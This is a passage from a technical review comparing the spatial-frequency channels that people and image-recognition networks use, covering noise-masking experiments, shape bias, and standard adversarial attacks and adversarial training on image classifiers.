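# Human and Machine Vision: Shared Spatial Frequencies and Shared Robustness

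## Spatial frequencies, adversarial perturbations and what a shared mechanism would mean

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which training tunes on labelled examples. Networks that recognise objects are usually trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The best ones recognise objects in ordinary pictures about as well as people do, but they can do far worse on deliberately altered pictures, because a change too faint for a person to notice may be enough to make a network label a cat as a truck. Vision scientists and machine-learning researchers have therefore looked for whatever protects human vision, partly because they hope to build it into networks.

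*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) found that people recognise objects through a band of spatial frequencies one octave wide, while networks depend on a band two to four times as wide. This difference might explain human robustness. However, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that tiny targeted image changes alter the responses of neurons late in the macaque visual system about as easily as those of units in networks trained to resist such changes, which raises doubt about how robust human vision is.

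### Images as sums of gratings

A grating is a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly, like a wave. Fourier analysis expresses any image as a sum of gratings. Each grating has a frequency (how closely its stripes are packed), an orientation, an amplitude (how strong its contrast is) and a phase (where its bright stripes fall). Adding all the gratings gives back the original image. *Visual crowding illustrates the inadequacy of local vs. global* (2014) points out that information is lost only when someone filters out some of the frequencies or phases.

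Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. The width of the image is a convenient distance for comparing people with networks. At 28 cycles per image, 28 pairs of light and dark stripes fit across the image. Many networks take images 224 pixels wide, so one cycle covers 8 pixels at 28 cycles per image and 4 pixels at 56. The finest stripes such an image can hold are one pixel wide, which gives 112 cycles per image.

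An octave is a doubling of frequency. The bands from 28 to 56 and from 56 to 112 cycles per image are each one octave, although the second is twice as wide in cycles per image. Counting in octaves is practical because a set of images whose amplitude falls in inverse proportion to frequency has equal contrast in every octave (Lieber, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*).

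Cycles per image measure spatial frequency relative to the picture, regardless of viewing distance. The spatial frequency at the retina does depend on viewing distance, so vision scientists measure it in cycles per degree of visual angle. Lieber and colleagues showed images that spanned 4 degrees at a distance of 142 cm, so a grating of 28 cycles per image would have 7 cycles per degree. At twice the distance, the image would span about 2 degrees and the same grating would have about 14 cycles per degree. A network has no viewing distance, so cycles per image is the only unit that applies to both humans and networks. However, a human result in cycles per image holds only at distances where the eye can resolve the frequency band in question.

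*The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception* (Kauffmann, Ramanoël and Peyrin, 2014), a review of brain research, assigns coarse information (the global shape and layout of a scene) to low frequencies and edges and fine detail to high ones. Lieber and colleagues illustrate this with photographs filtered around 4, 8, 16 and 32 cycles per image, in which the higher bands show more of the scene. In a 224-pixel image, one cycle at 4 cycles per image is 56 pixels wide, so that band can show only a few soft blobs. The middle bands can show parts such as an ear or a handle, and the top octave contains fur, grain and the crispness of edges.

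High frequencies can reasonably be associated with texture, but shape is not confined to low frequencies. Lieber and colleagues found that people tell natural-looking textures from matched noise mainly by high frequencies, and that this is due to where the textures carry their information, not to a quirk of the visual system. The sharp edges of an outline also have power at high frequencies, and Kauffmann and colleagues caution that both low and high frequencies may convey global form. A network that relies on high frequencies therefore need not be ignoring shape.

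### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small image change computed to alter a response as much as possible. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found such perturbations in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) by searching for barely visible changes that maximised a network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data.

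Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations mainly because they behave too linearly. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the shifts push the unit's response in the same direction, and it rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs (three colour values per pixel), so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the response. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar magnitude, the random total is typically smaller by a factor of about 388, the square root of 150,528, which makes ordinary noise a poor guide to the worst case.

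The literature uses two measures to define a "small" perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the perturbation's ordinary length as a vector in 150,528 dimensions. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest size allowed under the chosen norm. When colour values run from 0 to 1, L-infinity budgets usually appear as fractions of 255, because standard image files store 256 levels per colour.

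To convert, suppose an attack uses its whole L-infinity budget on every value:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3 \times \epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,\epsilon$$

No perturbation within that L-infinity budget can have a larger L2 size.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by one level | 1/255 | 1.5 |
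| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1.73 |
| Every value shifted by four levels | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| Every value shifted by 32 levels | 32/255 | 48.7 |

The single-pixel change has an L2 norm of $\sqrt{3}$, since three colour values each move by 1. This is slightly larger than the norm of moving the entire picture by one level. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about two-thirds of a level.

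The two budgets still permit different attacks. An L2 budget of 6.1 would allow twelve pixels to flip from black to white, which an L-infinity budget of 4/255 forbids. The factor of 388 also applies only to this image size. For the 32 × 32 colour images in CIFAR10, another common test set, it is about 55. The scale is still useful for comparing studies of networks, neurons and people, because their budgets differ widely. Guo and colleagues used L2 sizes up to 10 on neurons, and they convert the 32/255 used in an earlier experiment on human viewers to an L2 size of 48.7.

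### How attacks and adversarial training work

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the network's loss (its measure of error) with respect to every colour value, then moves each value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and has become the standard test, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Under an L-infinity budget it goes as follows:

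1. Start from the image plus random noise that lies within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value.
3. Move each value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back to the limit any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then perhaps begin again from new noise and keep the most damaging result.

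In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Under an L2 budget the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length.

PGD might miss the worst perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated worse cases could exist. Robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget, is therefore an optimistic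 figure, since a stronger attack can only lower it.

PGD uses the network's gradient, so it requires full access to the network and is called a white-box attack. An attacker without access can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target. These transferred attacks are weaker. The CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transferred ones. Nobody has the gradient of a brain, so attacks on a neuron or a person have to be computed on a model, and the vulnerability they uncover is a lower bound on the true vulnerability.

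Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum, which for $n$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ comes to:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner part searches for the allowed perturbation $\delta_i$ that most increases the loss on image $x_i$. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the average loss over all the images low under these perturbations. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats. This training covers only perturbations in the set $\mathcal{S}$, so a network trained against an L2 budget of 3 is not guaranteed to be robust to a budget of 10, or to blur.

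### The visual pathway and shape bias

In primates, object recognition depends on the ventral visual pathway, which runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the brain through the cortical areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026) summarises evidence that neurons in V1 respond to short edges at particular orientations, those in V4 to the curvature of an object's boundary, and those in IT to more complex shapes over a larger part of the visual field. Responses late in the pathway also tolerate changes in an object's position and size. Guo and colleagues treat IT as loosely equivalent to the last layer of a network before its final decision, which lets them compare single neurons with single network units. Preference for low spatial frequencies grows along the pathway, which is one reason some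 researchers suspected that low frequencies make human vision robust.

Shape bias is a measure of behaviour. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people and networks to choose among 16 categories. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

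$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People scored 95.9%, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 22.1%. Subramanian and colleagues give the human score from the same line of work as 0.99, but they describe the score as a share of all the images, so the studies define it slightly differently.

Researchers dispute how much the number means. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the human figure may be inflated too, since participants answered by clicking on category icons, which could have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision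 Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raises networks' scores even though the object's shape is unchanged. The gap between 96% and 22% is too wide for these problems to explain easily, but small differences between networks are not very reliable. The test also shows only which cue determines the answer when shape and texture conflict, not how much a network relies on either in an ordinary photograph.

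### Three meanings of a shared mechanism, and three tests

The claim that a network is robust because it sees as people do could mean three things. Both might use the same band of spatial frequencies. Both might rely on the same features, meaning the same informative patterns in the image. Or both might organize their internal responses in the same way, so that objects that produce similar responses in one also produce similar responses in the other.

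Two systems that use the same features must draw on the same frequencies, because every feature has some frequency content, but drawing on the same frequencies does not mean they use the same features. The octave from 28 to 56 cycles per image, for example, can contain both the contour of a cup's handle and the weave of the tablecloth under it. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which part of the spectrum a network uses from what it extracts there. Evidence for shared features therefore has to be more specific than a spectrum. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) provides one example: averaging the perturbations from many networks brought out patterns that people can recognise, including the shape of a frog.

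Shao and colleagues measure a different property, the arrangement of responses. They take 1,000 photographs, compute the distance between a network's responses to every pair, do the same for a brain region's responses, and correlate the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that the network and the brain region have similar representational geometry. Their features need not match unit by unit, because rotating the whole cloud of responses changes every unit's behaviour but none of the distances.

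Three kinds of test can help assess any version of the claim. The easiest is correlation, which involves measuring the property and the robustness of many networks and checking whether they rise together. Subramanian and colleagues report this kind of link between a network's frequency band and its robustness. The weakness of such evidence is that a training method might change both without either affecting the other.

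A sufficiency test makes a network rely on a particular frequency band and checks whether robustness follows. Shao and colleagues did this by training networks on images in which they preserved the structure of one band and scrambled the phases of the rest. A null result is informative only if training moved the network's reliance into the intended band, so they measured that too. They also used a weak and a strong version of the treatment, because a real cause should have a larger effect when the treatment is stronger.

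A necessity test removes the property and checks whether robustness falls. It needs a comparison band, since losing any information may reduce robustness. A network deprived of one band can also rely on the others, which is hard to control for. This reliance may hide a real need for the missing band, or may reduce robustness simply because the substitutes are worse.

The tests of whether a frequency band is sufficient or necessary for robustness come from networks, because experimenters can't retrain a person from scratch on scrambled photographs. With people, they can add noise to one band at a time and see when recognition fails. This tests whether the band is necessary for recognising objects, but it does not test whether the same band protects people against adversarial perturbations.

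## How the band of frequencies that people use is measured

### From hearing to letters

The method of adding noise to one band at a time comes from research on hearing. In 1940, the American physicist Harvey Fletcher published work on how background noise stops a listener from hearing a pure tone. According to course notes from Appalachian State University, he centred a band of noise on the tone, kept widening the band without changing the density of the noise, and measured the faintest tone the listener could still detect. Carlyon (1995) explains in *Fletcher and the power spectrum model of hearing* that only the noise close to the tone's frequency masked it. Widening the band therefore makes the tone harder to hear at first, then has no further effect.

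The standard explanation is that a listener detects the tone through a filter in the ear that passes a limited band of frequencies. The threshold depends on how much noise energy gets through that filter. Researchers can't observe the filter directly, but they can infer its shape by measuring which noise raises the threshold, a method called critical-band masking.

In 1968, Campbell and Robson found that people detect and distinguish gratings through filters selective for spatial frequency, according to *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition* (Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli, 2024). These filters are probably in V1, where each responds to its own range of frequencies and orientations, according to Columbia University's *Multiple Visual Pattern Analyzers*. Early measurements found that a filter was one to two octaves wide. Many filters work in parallel,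 which is why people can see both broad blobs and fine stripes, but people may not use all of them to recognise something.

Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, masked letters with noise and found that people identify a letter through a single narrow filter, even when its whole spectrum is available. This was surprising because people can identify a letter from almost any part of its spectrum. Oruc and Landy, in *Letter identification*, point out that every band contains enough information to tell letters apart, and that people use the information about equally well in each band when they see only that band.

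To infer a filter from noise thresholds, researchers must assume that the visual system filters the image linearly before making a decision. If so, when two noises share no frequencies, the extra contrast energy a letter needs with both present should equal the sum of the extra energy it needs with each alone. Solomon and Pelli tested this prediction and found that the effects nearly added up, according to *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026).

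Majaj, Pelli and colleagues extended the work in 2002 to many fonts, alphabets and letter sizes, and estimated that the letter channel is 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves wide. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, cite the 1994 figure as about two octaves, whereas Subramanian and colleagues describe the same channel as one octave wide. One octave is therefore at the narrow end of what the letter studies support.

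### Fourteen people and 1,100 photographs

In 2023, Subramanian and colleagues used 1,100 ImageNet photographs to test whether people use a wider band of frequencies to recognise objects in photographs than to recognise letters. One might expect a wider band because photographs can contain anything from a large elephant to a small bird, while letters are all rather alike. They grouped the photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle, clock and oven, because no participant could memorise ImageNet's original 1,000 categories.

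The researchers cropped each picture to 224 × 224 pixels and converted it to greyscale, since it is unclear what noise should mean in a colour image. They then reduced its contrast to 20% of the original to leave room for the noise. At full contrast, strong noise would push many pixels past pure black or pure white, and limiting those pixels to black or white would change the noise.

Gaussian noise was filtered into one of seven octave-wide bands, with nominal centres of 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The four strengths in seven bands, plus a condition without noise, made 29 conditions.

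Fourteen people did the task online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each received $20 for about an hour. A trial went as follows:

1. The participant clicked on a cross in the middle of the screen, which brought their gaze to the centre.
2. A picture appeared there with 16 category buttons below it.
3. The participant clicked on a category, with no time limit.

Participants completed 50 training trials with feedback, then five blocks of 210 trials without feedback. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who scored below 50% on pictures without noise.

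For each of the seven bands, the researchers then looked for the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. This is near the middle of the usable range, since guessing among 16 categories gives 6.25% and people score well above 80% on the grey, low-contrast pictures without noise. A low threshold means that a little noise in that band spoils recognition, so recognition depends on that band. When the threshold is high, people can still recognise objects through strong noise, even if they see the noise clearly. For example, they can see a coarse, cloudy pattern over a picture of a dog and still recognise the dog.

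### From seven thresholds to one octave

To turn the thresholds into a channel, Subramanian and colleagues first put them on a scale of five steps. A band scored 4 if noise of 0.02 was enough to bring accuracy to 50%, 3 if it took 0.04, 2 if it took 0.08 and 1 if it took 0.16. It scored 0 if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%. They then fitted a Gaussian curve to the seven scores:

$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

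Here $x$ is the position of the band in octaves, counted from 0 for the lowest band to 6 for the highest. $A$ is the height of the peak, $\mu$ its position and $\sigma$ the spread. The width of the channel is the distance between the two points where the curve falls to half its height. Setting the exponential to one half gives

$$(x-\mu)^2 = 2\sigma^2\ln 2 = \sigma^2\ln 4$$

so each point lies $\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ from the centre, and

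$$\text{width} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4} \approx 2.355\,\sigma$$

For the averaged human data, $\sigma$ was about 0.425 octaves, which gives a full width at half height of $2 \times 0.425 \times 1.177 = 1.00$ octave. The fitted $\mu$ was 4.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth bands, which puts the centre at $1.75 \times 2^{4.5} = 39.6$ cycles per image. The half-height points are at 28 and 56 cycles per image.

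Subramanian and colleagues concluded that people recognise objects through the same one-octave channel that they use for letters and gratings, and called it a canonical feature of human object recognition. The evidence supports this only for the channel's width, where the measurements agree given the large uncertainty in the letter figure. The positions are harder to compare. Chung and colleagues give the letter channel as one to three cycles per letter. An object that fills half the width of a photograph would span about 20 cycles at the centre of the photograph channel, so people seem to use much finer detail, relative to the object's size, to recognise a dog than a letter.

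### How much the data can resolve

The fitted numbers also allow a check on the width. A curve with a peak of 4, a centre of 4.5 and a $\sigma$ of 0.425 is 2.0 high at the bands labelled 28 and 56, and less than 0.01 at the other five. The averaged scores used for the fit were therefore almost certainly 2 in those two bands and 0 in the rest. That would mean noise of 0.08 brought accuracy to 50% in two neighbouring bands, and no noise level in the experiment did so in any other band.

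Seven scores like these can't establish that the width is 1.00 octave. A curve with a peak of 3 and a width of 1.31 octaves comes within a tenth of a step of every score. A curve with a peak of 8 and a width of 0.71 octaves fits slightly better than the published one, although its peak lies above the top of the scale. The noise bands are too coarse to measure the width precisely, because they are an octave wide and an octave apart. Even an extremely narrow channel on the border between two bands would be disrupted by noise in both and look about an octave wide.

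The five-step scale makes this worse, since a threshold can change only by factors of two. The same analysis gave EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-169, two networks of quite different design, identical values for all three parameters to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the thresholds were continuous.

Individual results are noisier still. Each person saw only about 31 pictures for each combination of band and strength, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the widths averaged 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves, compared with 1.00 for the averaged data. Averaging people whose channels are centred on different frequencies should, if anything, widen the curve, so the narrower figure probably results from the coarse scale. The individual centres agreed much better, at 39.1 ± 3.0 cycles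 per image.

The experiment rules out a broad channel. If people depended on three or four octaves, noise would have been harmful in three or four neighbouring bands, but in the averaged data it was harmful in only two. The contrast with networks depends much more on this upper limit on the channel's width than on the exact figure of one octave.

Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues reanalyzed the same 14 people's answers with a better model. It predicts the chance of a correct answer under each noise condition and uses every trial, so it doesn't need to round the thresholds. They found a width of 1.5 octaves, but they also changed the definition of width to the range over which the noise power needed to halve accuracy is no more than twice its minimum. On the older scale, a doubling of power is half a step, so by this definition the 2023 curve would be only about 0.44 octaves wide, less than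 a third of the new estimate. Because the width depends so much on the fitting method and the definition, a fair comparison between people and networks has to use the same ones for both, as the 2023 paper did.

The new analysis also puts the channel at around 19 cycles per image, an octave below the earlier 39.6. A change of model alone could hardly cause this shift, because the harmful noise was in the bands labelled 28 and 56. The cause may be that the labels are too high. A picture 224 pixels wide holds nothing above 112 cycles per image, so no octave-wide band can be centred at 112, and the top band must lie lower than its label. Moving every label down by an octave would turn 39.6 into 19.8. If this is right, the human channel lies nearer to 14 to 28 cycles per image than to 28 to 56. The comparison with networks would still hold, because they were tested with the same noise and any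 error in the labels would shift both channels equally.

### Picture size and viewing distance

The online participants chose their own viewing distance and used their own screens, so the experiment can locate the channel in cycles per image but not in cycles per degree. Whether this matters depends on how the channel changes with the size of the image on the retina.

The channel could be fixed relative to the object, at a constant number of cycles per image, or relative to the eye, at a constant number of cycles per degree. The early letter studies favoured the first possibility. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* reports a test over a much wider range, with letters from 0.07 to 10 degrees in size and scripts as different as Bookman and Chinese. The researchers described each letter by its line frequency, which is the average number of lines that a ruler laid across the letter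 would cross, divided by the letter's size. The channel frequency rose only as the 2/3 power of line frequency, rather than in proportion to it as they had expected.

In *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) did the experiment with photographs. Seven people viewed 1,050 ImageNet pictures through square windows 3, 6 or 12 degrees wide and classified them into the same 16 categories. The channel was again about 1.5 octaves wide, and its centre followed the same 2/3 power law.

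Under that law, the centre in cycles per degree falls as the 2/3 power of picture size. Multiplying by the size gives the centre in cycles per image, which rises as the 1/3 power. The table applies the law starting from a centre of 39.6 cycles per image in a picture 6 degrees wide. That starting point is only an illustration, because nobody knows how large the pictures appeared to the online participants.

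| Width of the picture | Centre in cycles per image | Centre in cycles per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 31.4 | 10.5 |
| 6 degrees | 39.6 | 6.6 |
| 12 degrees | 49.9 | 4.2 |

A fourfold change in apparent size moves the channel's centre by two-thirds of an octave in cycles per image and four-thirds of an octave in cycles per degree, so cycles per image is the more stable unit. Uncontrolled viewing distance probably blurred the averaged data a little, but it is unlikely to have moved the channel far or made it narrow.

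The online participants could look around a noisy picture for a minute, which might have allowed an unusual strategy. In the newer experiment, Yancy and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, barely long enough for one eye movement, and still found a narrow channel.

### Whether the channel is fixed

People might use a narrow channel because their visual system is limited or because the useful information in photographs lies there. Ideal observers, which are mathematical procedures that make the best possible use of the information available to them, can help separate these explanations. Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026), in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, tested five of them on ImageNet pictures in filtered noise. Low-frequency noise harmed their performance most, and the harm declined steadily towards high frequencies,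 with no peak in the middle of the spectrum. Photographs thus contain plenty of useful low-frequency information that people evidently don't rely on. The comparison isn't exact, because the ideal observers had to choose among 1,000 categories rather than 16, but it suggests that the narrow channel reflects a limit of the visual system.

A limit in the viewer could still change with the image. Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli measured the channel for the same 16 categories with and without the background of the photograph. They proposed that people may use spatial frequency to separate an object from its background, by attending to frequencies that the object has and the background lacks. If so, removing the background should let people use more of the spectrum. Removing it raised the median channel width from 1 to roughly 1.5 octaves.

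This fits their idea, but the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The change is only half an octave, which is half the spacing of the noise bands in the original experiment and about as large as the differences between individuals. The newer analyses also give 1.5 octaves for pictures with their backgrounds intact.

Letters provide further evidence that the channel can shift in frequency. Young and Smithson, in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel*, credit Majaj and colleagues with showing that filtering the letters changes the channel's tuning even when letter size stays the same. Oruc and Landy describe their findings as evidence for scale dependence "but not for fixed channels". Across gratings, letters and photographs, people use a band one to two octaves wide, and its position depends on the size and content of what they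 are looking at.

All the human measurements on photographs come from one group at New York University and use the same noise strengths and 16 categories. The 2026 experiment is a real replication because it recruited new people and controlled the display. However, a measurement by another laboratory, with noise bands half an octave wide, would do more to establish the width of the band people use.

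### The same band in the visual cortex

Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues also looked for the channel in the brain. Ten volunteers viewed ten photographs mixed with the same kinds of noise while an MRI scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity. The researchers recorded the pattern of activity that each clean picture evoked in a given brain area. A computer then matched the pattern from each noisy picture to the closest clean one. The noise frequencies that disrupted this matching define a recognition band for that area.

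The recognition band is the range of noise frequencies that interferes with telling pictures apart. It was about two octaves wide and stayed at about the same frequency in every area from V1 to the ventral temporal cortex, a late stage of the human ventral pathway. When noise was shown alone, the range that areas responded to widened from about two octaves in V1 to about five in the ventral temporal cortex. The noise power needed to halve the accuracy of the matching was eight times higher in the ventral temporal cortex than in V1. The researchers infer that V1 sets the band and that later areas become better at separating a scene from noise.

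However, the matching task was easier than recognition. It used one photograph for each of ten categories, so any difference between the ten pictures, including their layout, was enough to tell them apart. The volunteers also weren't trying to recognise anything, but were watching for colour changes in a dot at the centre of the screen. The results show which noise disrupts the picture information that a scanner can pick up, which may not be the information people use to name an object.

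Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues suggest that the visual system loses useful information but becomes more robust by reading out a narrow band of frequencies. Their scans can't test the claim about robustness, because all the noise in the experiment was random.

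## How the band used by networks compares, and its link to robustness

Subramanian and colleagues compared networks with people by giving the same noisy pictures to networks that other researchers had already trained. These included convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and vision transformers, which cut it into patches and relate the patches to each other. They also included ten versions of ResNet-50 from one published series that differ only in the L2 budget used for adversarial training, which ranges from 0 to 5.

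A network had to reach 50% accuracy on the grey, low-contrast pictures without noise, because otherwise there would be no threshold to measure. Of 88 networks, 76 met this requirement. The researchers used a standard rescaling of pixel values to match the networks' training data. Without it, only 20 of the 76 got above 50%. The networks choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the researchers averaged the probabilities within each of the 16 everyday categories and took the highest average as the answer. They then found the seven noise thresholds and fitted the same Gaussian curve as for people.

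### How wide the network channels are

Noise harmed the networks over a much wider range of frequencies than it harmed people. Subramanian and colleagues report widths from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B, a vision transformer, to 5.98 octaves for the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 1. They summarise these widths as two to four times the human width.

The fitted parameters in their supplement don't quite match these extremes. ViT-B has a width of 3.5 octaves there, and the narrowest channel, at 2.3 octaves, belongs to Noisy Student, a very large convolutional network. The ResNet-50 with a budget of 1 has no entry, and the supplement lists it among the 12 networks that failed on the grey pictures. Three other networks on that list do have entries, with widths of 5.5, 7.7 and 8.9 octaves. These errors affect the ends of the range much more than the middle. The 74 different networks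 with entries have a median width of about 4.2 octaves.

The widest estimates are the least reliable. The centres of the seven noise bands span six octaves, so a channel about six octaves wide fills the whole tested range, and the data can't show where it ends. For roughly 60 of the 74 networks, the upper half-height point lies above the centre of the highest noise band, so its position is an extrapolation from the fitted curve. Noise near the top of the spectrum harms these networks, but the experiment doesn't show how much further their channels would extend if the pictures had finer detail.

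The coarse five-step scale limits the precision of the network widths, as it does for the human width. The 74 networks have only 34 different fitted curves. For example, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have the same curve, even though ResNet-101 has twice as many layers. The supplement also includes two ResNet-50s without adversarial training, one from a standard software library and one from the adversarial series with its budget set to 0. Their widths are 4.0 and 4.5 octaves, so widths can differ by half an octave without a meaningful difference between the networks.

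The human width of 1.00 octave comes from a curve fitted to the averaged data of 14 people, whereas each network is a single observer. The average of the individual human fits, 1.43 octaves, is therefore a fairer comparison. The median network's band is about three times that width, and Noisy Student's is about 1.6 times. Individual people varied by about half an octave around their average, so Noisy Student's width might fall within the human range, but the typical network's is still well outside it.

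### Whether people use a subset of the networks' frequencies

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the network channel extends both above and below the human one, which would mean people use a subset of the frequencies networks use. Width alone can't establish this, because the overlap also depends on where the network channel is centred. A channel 2.3 octaves wide and centred at 7 cycles per image would run from about 3 to 16 and miss the human channel completely. A 4-octave channel centred at 14 would run from 3.5 to 56 and just contain it.

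The supplement gives a centre for every network, which makes the claim easy to check. The half-height points lie $1.18\sigma$ octaves on either side of the fitted centre $\mu$. On this measure, all 74 networks contain the whole band from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Their centres run from about 24 to 56, on both sides of the human centre of 39.6. A few examples show how much room there is:

| Observer | Width in octaves | Lower half-height point | Upper half-height point |
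|---|---|---|---|
| People, averaged | 1.0 | 28 | 56 |
| Noisy Student | 2.3 | 15 | 71 |
| ViT-L, a larger vision transformer | 3.0 | 11 | 94 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.0 | 10 | 156 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.25 | 6.4 | 3 | about 280 |

The half-height points are given in cycles per image, as labeled in the experiment. The last two upper values exceed 112, the highest frequency the pictures can contain. This is partly due to the extrapolation, but Subramanian and colleagues also say they checked the noise in the top band and found it between 112 and 224 cycles per image. Their check makes it more likely that the labels are too high, as the later human measurements suggested, but the subset result would still hold if they were.

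The result is about frequencies only, not about the features that people and networks extract from them.

### Width and overall tolerance of noise

Networks also tolerated less noise than people in the two frequency bands inside the human channel. People's accuracy fell to 50% in these bands when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.08. ResNet-50 reached that threshold at about 0.03, according to its fitted curve. Every network in the supplement has a lower fitted threshold than people in both bands.

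The strongest noise in the test was 0.16, and any band where an observer withstood it got the lowest score, whether the true threshold was 0.17 or far higher. An observer with a high tolerance at all frequencies will reach this limit in most bands. Its filter will therefore look narrower than an equally selective filter in a less tolerant observer, which will show a threshold in many bands.

ResNet-50 illustrates how large this effect might be. If it could withstand about 2.6 times as much noise at every frequency, it would match people in the two bands of the human channel. Most of its thresholds in the lower bands would then exceed 0.16, the strongest noise tested, and disappear from the measurement. A curve fitted to the remaining thresholds would be about 2.7 octaves wide, down from 4.0. A good part of the difference between people and ResNet-50 could therefore come from noise tolerance.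 The rest could come from frequency selectivity, since people withstood the strongest noise in the bands just outside the human channel, where the adjusted ResNet-50 would still fail.

A test with stronger noise would distinguish between the two explanations, but the researchers would have to reduce the pictures' contrast even further to make room for the noise.

### The correlations with shape bias and robustness

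Subramanian and colleagues then asked whether the channel could explain two other differences between people and networks. They described each network's channel by its width, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity, which is higher when less noise at the centre frequency is needed to reduce accuracy to 50%. They compared these properties with the network's shape bias and its accuracy under a white-box PGD attack.

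Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Width alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias across the 76 networks, and the three properties together explained 51%. People fit the same trend, with a narrower channel and a stronger shape bias than any of the networks.

With this many networks, the correlation is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less clear. Most of the networks had a shape bias of only 0.1 to 0.2. The exceptions were mainly vision transformers and scaled-up convolutional networks such as Noisy Student, which differ from ordinary networks in design, size and training data. Any of these differences could both strengthen shape bias and narrow the channel, without one effect causing the other. One network in the supplement was trained entirely on pictures whose original textures had been replaced, which forces a network to use shape. Its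 channel was 3.7 octaves wide, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50, but the test can't reliably resolve so small a difference.

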